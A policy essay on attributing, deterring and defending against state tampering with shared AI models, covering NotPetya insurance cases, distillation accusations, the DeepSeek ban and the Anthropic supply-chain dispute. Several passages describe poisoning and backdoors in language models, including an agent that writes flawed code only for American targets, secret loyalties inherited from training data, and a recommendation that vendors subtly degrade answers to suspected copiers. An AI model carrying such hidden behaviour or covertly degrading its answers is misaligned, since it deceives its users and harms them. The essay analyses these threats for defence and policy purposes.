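Merck claimed its $1.4 billion loss from NotPetya under insurance policies that covered most kinds of property damage. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. If NotPetya counted as "hostile or warlike," the claim would depend on whether Russia had launched it.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. Both courts read the exclusion as applying only to military action, and found that an attack spread through commercial accounting software did not qualify. Merck would win even if Russia was responsible, so the courts did not have to decide who was. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear their appeal.

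Attribution may matter more under newer insurance policies. In 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers to exclude severe state-backed cyberattacks from specialised cyber insurance and to set out how they would decide whether a state was responsible. One set of template clauses gave most weight to a statement by the government of the country where the affected computers were. A victim could then lose its cover because of a short official statement based on evidence that neither it nor its insurer is allowed to see. Governments would also know that blaming a foreign state could leave their own companies uninsured.

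An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, but the customer first has to prove its loss. Merck could show thousands of ruined computers, but a company that lost a few sales because a shared model slightly favoured its competitor would have trouble proving its loss.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

An accusation made by three American agencies in September 2026 shows how much the wording matters. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from American models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies add that this happened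 "Likely with Chinese government awareness".

If the agencies used "likely" in the usual way, they thought there was a 55–80% chance that the government knew about the copying. Their summary gives no confidence level. The chance that the government directed the copying can't be higher, because it could not direct something it didn't know about. Officials might have ordered the campaigns, encouraged them, or only read about them in the American press. Only an order, or comparable control, would make the copying China's own act under Article 8.

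A state's awareness can matter legally, because the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. To rely on that rule, the United States would have to show that the copying violated its rights under international law, but the agencies mainly describe breaches of the vendors' terms of use and regional restrictions.

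The accusation had grown more specific since the spring. In April, a White House memo had blamed entities "principally based in China", and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that large-scale copying took place, but it may not be independent of the agencies' evidence, because both could come from the vendors' logs. Those logs are also hard to interpret because, according to the agencies,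 the Chinese companies bought access through resellers that hid who was asking.

The agencies published enough detail for outsiders to find an error, which would have been impossible with a one-line statement of high confidence. They write that DeepSeek copied answers from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models were available. It later updated both R1 and V3, so the copied answers could have gone into newer versions, but the stated period is wrong for at least three models. The error suggests that nobody checked the details very carefully, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

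Copying a model's abilities is different from secretly altering a model that others use, but one of the agencies' recommendations comes close to secret alteration. They advise American vendors to "subtly alter responses" for customers they suspect of copying, so that the copies turn out worse. If a vendor suspected the wrong customer, a legitimate business would get deliberately worse answers without knowing why. Investigators who later found an odd flaw in a Chinese model would also have to consider whether it came from an American vendor's altered answers.

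### Did the change move the price?

Economists often use an event study to estimate how a piece of news affected a share price. They first work out how the share usually moves with the market, then compare what happened with what they would have expected:

**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

In a common version, the expected return is α + β × the market's return. Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%, the expected return is 0.6%. If the share instead falls by 4.4%, its abnormal return is −5%.

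Researchers would next ask whether chance could explain this. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, a 5% move is 3.3 standard deviations, which rarely happens by chance. They would then check for other news that day, such as a profit warning. American courts regularly hear this kind of evidence in securities fraud cases.

The method works much less well when the same effect builds up slowly, because ordinary movements also accumulate. If daily movements are independent, the standard deviation over T days is 1.5% × √T.

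| Trading days over which a 5% effect builds up | Standard deviation of ordinary movements | Size of the effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| 250 (about a year) | 23.7% | 0.2 |

A common threshold for a convincing result is about two standard deviations. The effect easily exceeds that if it happens in a day, but can't be distinguished from ordinary movements if it takes a year. Small errors in α also add up over 250 days, so the slow effect is even harder to detect than the table suggests.

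Studying many affected companies together makes an effect easier to detect, because unrelated movements in their share prices partly cancel. With the figures above, researchers would need about 90 companies to detect a 5% effect that took a year to develop. But a state would probably favour its own firms in a few industries, and those firms' share prices tend to move together. These shared movements would not cancel, for the same reason that the shared trading errors described by Ross and colleagues did not.

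An event study also needs a date. The time of the false AP report is known to the second, but investigators may not know when somebody altered a model. If the change came with a vendor's update, the date of that update is a reasonable substitute. Even then, a hidden bias in purchases might not affect a company's share price until the company published its sales figures months later.

Investigators would usually do better to compare purchases by users of the altered model with those by similar buyers who used something else. This would work best if the vendor had released the update to randomly chosen customers several weeks before the rest, because a difference between the two groups would then be hard to attribute to the economy. A rollout as fast as that of OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update, which reached everyone within about a day, would leave little time for such a comparison.

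### The unexplained claim about March 2025

The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, published in June 2026, alleges a real-world case of the kind that has been missing. It says several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, "suggesting" that poisoning attacks had altered their data and market signals. The attacks supposedly distorted predictions, created small opportunities for profit and weakened confidence in risk models. The article describes the details as confidential and doesn't name an institution, a source or a suspect.

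The article's only evidence that anyone acted deliberately is the unusual trading itself. But worries about American tariffs had pushed the S&P 500 more than 10% below its February peak by the middle of March 2025, and trading models can behave strangely in such conditions without an attacker. The article names no suspect, so it gives no basis for judging whether a state was responsible. It also doesn't give the size of the economic effect or explain how anybody separated it from the rest of the market's movements.

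Even if the account is accurate, it describes altered data and market signals, not an altered model. The institutions may have run sound models on bad information, as in the experiments with false headlines. The article also doesn't indicate whether they used the same vendor.

The claim lacks public corroboration. Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Bloomberg Law Article on AI “Data Poisoning” Risks* (2025) shows that a lawyer warned asset managers about the risk of data poisoning that same month, but he did not report an attack. Google's analysts saw no direct attacks on AI models in 2025 by the state-linked groups they track. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because they might never see a bank's private trading system.

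Banks have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, since admitting it could frighten customers and show attackers what worked. Secrecy is therefore consistent with the claim, but equally consistent with a rumour or a misunderstood software fault. The article also uses the episode to argue for a new doctrine of financial defence, so its readers need more than an assurance that confidential details exist. The Atlantic Council's own DFRLab set a better example when it reported how many of the Pravda network's pages it had found in a publicly searchable archive.

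A financial regulator could help by confirming, without identifying any bank, how many institutions reported the problem, what kind of data was involved, whether the institutions shared a supplier, and whether investigators had ruled out an ordinary fault.

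## Deterring states and limiting the damage

A government that can't prove who altered a model will struggle to punish anyone, but punishment is only one way to discourage an attack. The American political scientist Joseph Nye described four in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Punishment harms the attacker afterwards, and denial makes an attack less likely to work. Entanglement deters a state whose own economy would suffer along with its victim's. Norms deter a state by damaging its reputation if it does something that others consider unacceptable.

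Nye thought comparisons with nuclear weapons were misleading, because nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack. He compared cyberattacks with crime, which governments try to reduce but don't expect to end. He also argued that only punishment depends on identifying the attacker. He is clearly right that denial doesn't, but his claim is less convincing for norms, because a state's reputation suffers only if others believe it broke the rule.

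### Punishment

The United States and its allies punished Russia for both NotPetya and SolarWinds. In March 2018, a month after the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, the US Treasury sanctioned five organisations and 19 people for offences that included the attack and interference in the 2016 election. The EU sanctioned the military intelligence unit it held responsible in July 2020, and the United States charged six officers that October. In April 2021 the United States responded to SolarWinds and other offences by expelling ten diplomats, sanctioning six Russian technology companies and barring American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return.

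Neither Russian service stopped hacking. About six weeks after the SolarWinds penalties, Microsoft reported that the same hackers had used a US aid agency's mailing account to send phishing emails to about 3,000 addresses. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that they had been reading its executives' email. The unit behind NotPetya tried to cut power to part of Ukraine in April 2022 and, according to Ukraine, disabled the country's largest mobile operator in December 2023.

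The penalties may still have had some effect. Since NotPetya, Russia has not released another self-spreading program that cost foreign companies billions. Fear of punishment might explain this, but so might the damage NotPetya reportedly did to Rosneft. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also changed Russia's aims and how much harm new sanctions could do to it. Each round of penalties covered several offences, so their effect on any one kind of attack is impossible to isolate.

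Secrecy makes punishment a weaker threat against someone who alters a model. Suppose a state expects to gain *B*, sees a probability *p* that others will catch and punish it, and expects the punishment to cost *C*. If it cares only about the average outcome, the threat deters it when:

**p × C > B**

Suppose a state would gain $2 billion by secretly changing a model, there is a 20% chance that anyone finds the change, and there is a 50% chance that investigators can then identify the right state. The probability of punishment is 10%, so the punishment would have to cost the state more than $20 billion to deter it. Better detection lowers that figure, so the audits described earlier could deter states as well as protect users.

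Some strategists doubt that threats are the right approach. Harknett and Nye (2017) debated the question in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?*. Harknett has argued elsewhere that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, so a defender should keep disrupting their operations instead of waiting to retaliate. The United States adopted a similar doctrine, "persistent engagement", in 2018. Nye, in an article for the Taipei Times (2019), thought it could strengthen deterrence by raising an attacker's costs. The doctrine is suited to stopping hackers who need working servers throughout an operation. Once a model has learned a planted preference, the attacker may no longer need a server that a defender could disrupt.

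### Entanglement

A state that crashed a rival's stock market could also hurt its own exporters, banks and investments, even if nobody identified it as the attacker. Nye expected this risk to influence China but to have little effect on North Korea. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (2017), which summarizes his argument, explains that North Korea has few links to the world economy. The thefts from Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026 fit that expectation, if the FBI is right that North Korea was behind both.

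Russia is somewhere in between. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022, so it has less left to lose in Western markets. But it still depends on oil sales, so a crash that lowered the oil price would cost it money.

Entanglement is a much weaker deterrent against a small, steady bias, because a state that steers foreign buyers towards its own suppliers benefits for as long as the bias lasts. An attacker can also limit the harm to itself. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the coding agent writes flawed code only when it detects signs of American software, so Chinese users of the same agent would be safe.

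China has something to lose if investigators catch it tampering with a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds help keep loss-making AI companies going. A confirmed backdoor in one popular model could hurt all of China's AI companies abroad. But the immediate loss of revenue might be small. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and have paid the developers nothing.

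Each time a government excludes a Chinese vendor, a tampered model can reach fewer users, but China also has less foreign business to lose by tampering.

### Norms and agreements

The UN experts who said in 2015 that accusations should be substantiated also agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of technology supply chains and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The UN General Assembly endorsed their report, but this norm is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties.

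American and Russian experts helped to write the norm, but it did not stop either state. The CIA kept Crypto AG until 2018, and the Russian operations through M.E.Doc and SolarWinds began after the experts had agreed on the norm. A backdoor in a model would fairly clearly count as a harmful hidden function, but governments could argue for years about whether a slight preference for one country's suppliers also counts.

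In 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed a narrower rule, under which states would promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms. The rule would cover a poisoned trading model but not a poisoned shopping assistant. The G20 group of large economies warned about cyberattacks on finance that year but did not adopt the rule.

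The nearest thing to a successful economic norm is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would steal companies' secrets online to help its own firms. The security company FireEye saw far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and China was reorganising its armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Nye (2022) argued in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* that norms need support from other forms of deterrence. The 2015 agreement is consistent with that, since Obama had also been threatening sanctions.

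The latest effort is a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, which the United States announced in September 2026 along with a channel for reporting incidents. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) described the channel in October as an American proposal for a notification system on incidents related to national security. Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

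A notification system is most useful for accidents, when both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding. A state that had secretly altered a model could not report it without confessing. The system could still help a government ask about suspicious behaviour before accusing anyone publicly. The two countries have no promise not to alter each other's commercial models, no definition of what such a promise would cover, and no way to check compliance. Checking would be especially hard because neither government is likely to show the other how its leading companies train their models. An agreement between the two would also leave out Russia and North Korea.

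### Denial

Defenders can try to keep an attack from succeeding even if they don't know who might attempt it. For a shared model, this means making tampering harder and limiting the damage when it happens anyway.

Filtering training data helps, but Banerjee and Aarne show that a filter would have to be very good. The 250 documents that made models write gibberish contained about 287,000 tokens. If a filter caught 99.9% of planted text, the attacker would have to publish a thousand times as much to get the same amount through, or 250,000 documents containing 287 million tokens. That would be only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. The Pravda network reportedly publishes that many documents in less than a month.

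This calculation probably makes filters look worse than they are. It assumes that 250 documents would be enough to teach a much larger model a behaviour more useful to an attacker than gibberish, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that a filter misses one document in a thousand however many there are, but a filter that recognises a network's web addresses can remove all of the network's articles. However, Banerjee and Aarne warn that strict filters also remove harmless text, which makes the model less capable.

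Once a manipulated model is in use, external limits can contain the damage. The automatic halts and loss limits in the simulated markets prevented crashes because they did not depend on the AI model's judgement. A firm could cap how much an agent may spend with one supplier, or require a person to approve large orders. Both measures are better at stopping a few large mistakes than a slight but consistent bias. If people review only orders over $10,000, an agent that slightly favours one seller across thousands of $100 orders never triggers a review.

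Banerjee and Aarne also suggest requiring several independent AI systems to agree before an agent takes a high-stakes action. This could catch a model that suddenly behaves very differently from the rest, but it would raise constant false alarms for ordinary purchases. In the mock shop described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular fitness watch 45% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 25%, so they must have disagreed at least 20% of the time without any tampering. A bias of two percentage points would not stand out among those disagreements.

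### Several vendors and a way to switch

If a firm divides its orders evenly among four unrelated models, tampering with one affects only a quarter of them. As the simulated markets showed, using different models helps much less against false information, because models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

Vendors may also have more in common than their customers realise, because two products with different names can use the same open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne add that developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors. A state that wanted to reach several vendors would look for such a common source.

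A company also needs to be able to switch models quickly if it finds a problem. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. IANS also reports that Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.

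The US military found in 2026 that removing an AI model can be hard. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. Senior officials at the NSA, which was still using Anthropic's Mythos, had argued that without the model it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

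An earlier version of the same model can serve as a temporary replacement if the tampering came with a recent update. But if the planted material was in the pre-training data, the earlier version may have learned from it too.

### The DeepSeek ban

Governments can also refuse to buy from a vendor they don't trust. In late July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but it didn't publish the order until October. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and that agencies had 60 days from its issue to request an exception. If the 60 days started in July, they ended before the department published the order.

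The department mainly cited data and security concerns. DeepSeek has servers in China, Chinese authorities might obtain sensitive American information, and researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. These are good reasons not to use the app, but they apply much less to a copy of the model running on an agency's own computers.

The case for going further is that hidden changes are hard to find. If no test can rule out a planted preference, a government might reasonably avoid vendors that a rival state can compel, as the Soviet Union did when it refused to buy from Crypto AG. The House committees also point to the cost of acting late. A congressional committee warned about the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

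China calls the ban protectionism. In the state-run Global Times, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the country's commerce ministry as accusing Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry has an interest in making that argument, but American policy gives it some support. The first group of recommendations in the House committees' report is about building American alternatives to Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A policy can serve both security and industry, but outsiders then can't easily tell which aim came first.

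The measures are also uneven. The order names DeepSeek, but Airbnb runs models from Alibaba, which is subject to the same Chinese laws. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put any company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named firms, over the alleged copying of American models. The list would do little against a tampered model anyway, because anyone can still download models from Z.ai, which is already on it.

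A limited ban may still influence companies it doesn't cover. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think software firms and cloud providers could change which models they use, partly because a supplier with both government and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product. China could also reduce American use of its models. Chan reports that in October China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models.

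### Products built on a banned model

The part of the order covering other companies' products is the hardest to enforce. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls tracking these products a major challenge. An agency can look for an app called DeepSeek, but it may have no way of knowing that a document search tool runs on a renamed copy of the model. The tool's supplier may not know either, if it bought the component from someone else.

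It is also unclear how closely a product must be connected to DeepSeek for the ban to apply. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers to produce a smaller model, and a product built on that model presumably falls under the ban. An American company might have used a few thousand DeepSeek answers among millions of other training examples. Counting that as a connection could extend the ban to products whose makers have no practical way to check for such answers, but excluding it would leave open one of the routes by which a bias could spread. Methods for tracing a model's ancestry can't settle such cases, because they worked only on average.

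A useful first step would be to require suppliers to declare which models and major training sources they used, and the House committees' recommendations include a section headed "Know What Is Running". Honest suppliers would bear most of the burden, and their declarations would be only as reliable as the information their own suppliers gave them. A false declaration would at least give the government grounds to cancel a contract without proving sabotage.

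Two articles on the law and policy site Just Security oppose a general ban on Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks would both harm American interests, and recommends testing, common standards and restrictions. Testing every model answers the charge of protectionism and would catch weaknesses such as R1's vulnerability to hijacking. It would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, so it is a better basis for ordinary commercial use than for use by intelligence agencies or stock exchanges.

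### The dispute over Anthropic

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind the DeepSeek order, is also central to a dispute with an American vendor, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The government normally applies this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile states, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

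In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different rule, was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

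On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

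The majority's concern has a sound technical basis, because any vendor can change its model in ways a customer can't easily detect, and for reasons unrelated to a foreign state. But the power to exclude vendors also lets a government punish one for refusing its demands. Hegseth openly demanded different contract terms and did not ask for a secret change to Claude. Still, a government that can threaten to cut a company off from military work also has leverage if it wants a secret change. A law meant to keep out vendors under foreign control could therefore help the government gain influence over domestic vendors. Requiring published evidence and letting the company reply before a designation takes effect would reduce that risk, though both would slow the response to a real emergency.

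### Four proposals for protecting American models

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four measures to the US government, all of them forms of denial.

The first is a programme of practice attacks in which intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms would separately try to tamper with models. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools. That exercise eventually contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for vendors with large federal contracts.

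A practice attack on a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions of dollars, so Banerjee and Aarne would use replicas and accept some loss of realism. They are unsure how to test pre-training data poisoning at all, since its effect may not be clear until the end of post-training. They also don't weigh the political drawback of inviting American intelligence agencies to practise getting into American AI companies and keep the results secret. This might worry foreign customers who remember Crypto AG.

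The second measure is a set of voluntary security standards from NIST, the agency that once published Dual EC. The standards would have three levels, based on how powerful an attacker the vendor can resist:

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies, in ordinary operations | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
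| 3 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, for several years | Almost $1 billion |

The third level depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Voluntary standards also have little effect on a vendor that would rather spend the money on a better model, though the government could buy only from vendors that meet them. All three levels describe attacks on a vendor, so they offer foreign customers little protection from a government that works with the vendor, as the CIA did with Crypto AG.

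The third measure is a centre where AI companies, data centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. The companies already have an agreement to share some information with each other, but not with the government. Banerjee and Aarne want legal protection for companies that discuss data poisoning, because competition law may not clearly allow such discussions. Their proposed members include no financial regulator or online marketplace, so the centre would receive reports of a break-in at a vendor but not of an odd pattern in what the vendor's customers were buying.

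Fourth, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers, one each for research on detecting tampered models, securing AI companies' infrastructure and safely using models that may be compromised. To attract people from industry, they would let the managers work for the government one or two days a week. This would probably widen the choice of candidates, but a manager who still worked for an AI company could influence research into that company's weaknesses.

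The government had already started on parts of this agenda. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, but it was meant for critical infrastructure operators that use AI, whereas Banerjee and Aarne want to include the companies that build the models. The plan also supported research on controlling AI systems. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, had been funding work on detecting backdoors since 2019. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of voluntary cybersecurity guidance for AI, but for organisations in general, not specifically for frontier developers facing foreign intelligence services. The House committees were still recommending better sharing of threat information in November 2026, which suggests existing arrangements fall short of what Banerjee and Aarne proposed.
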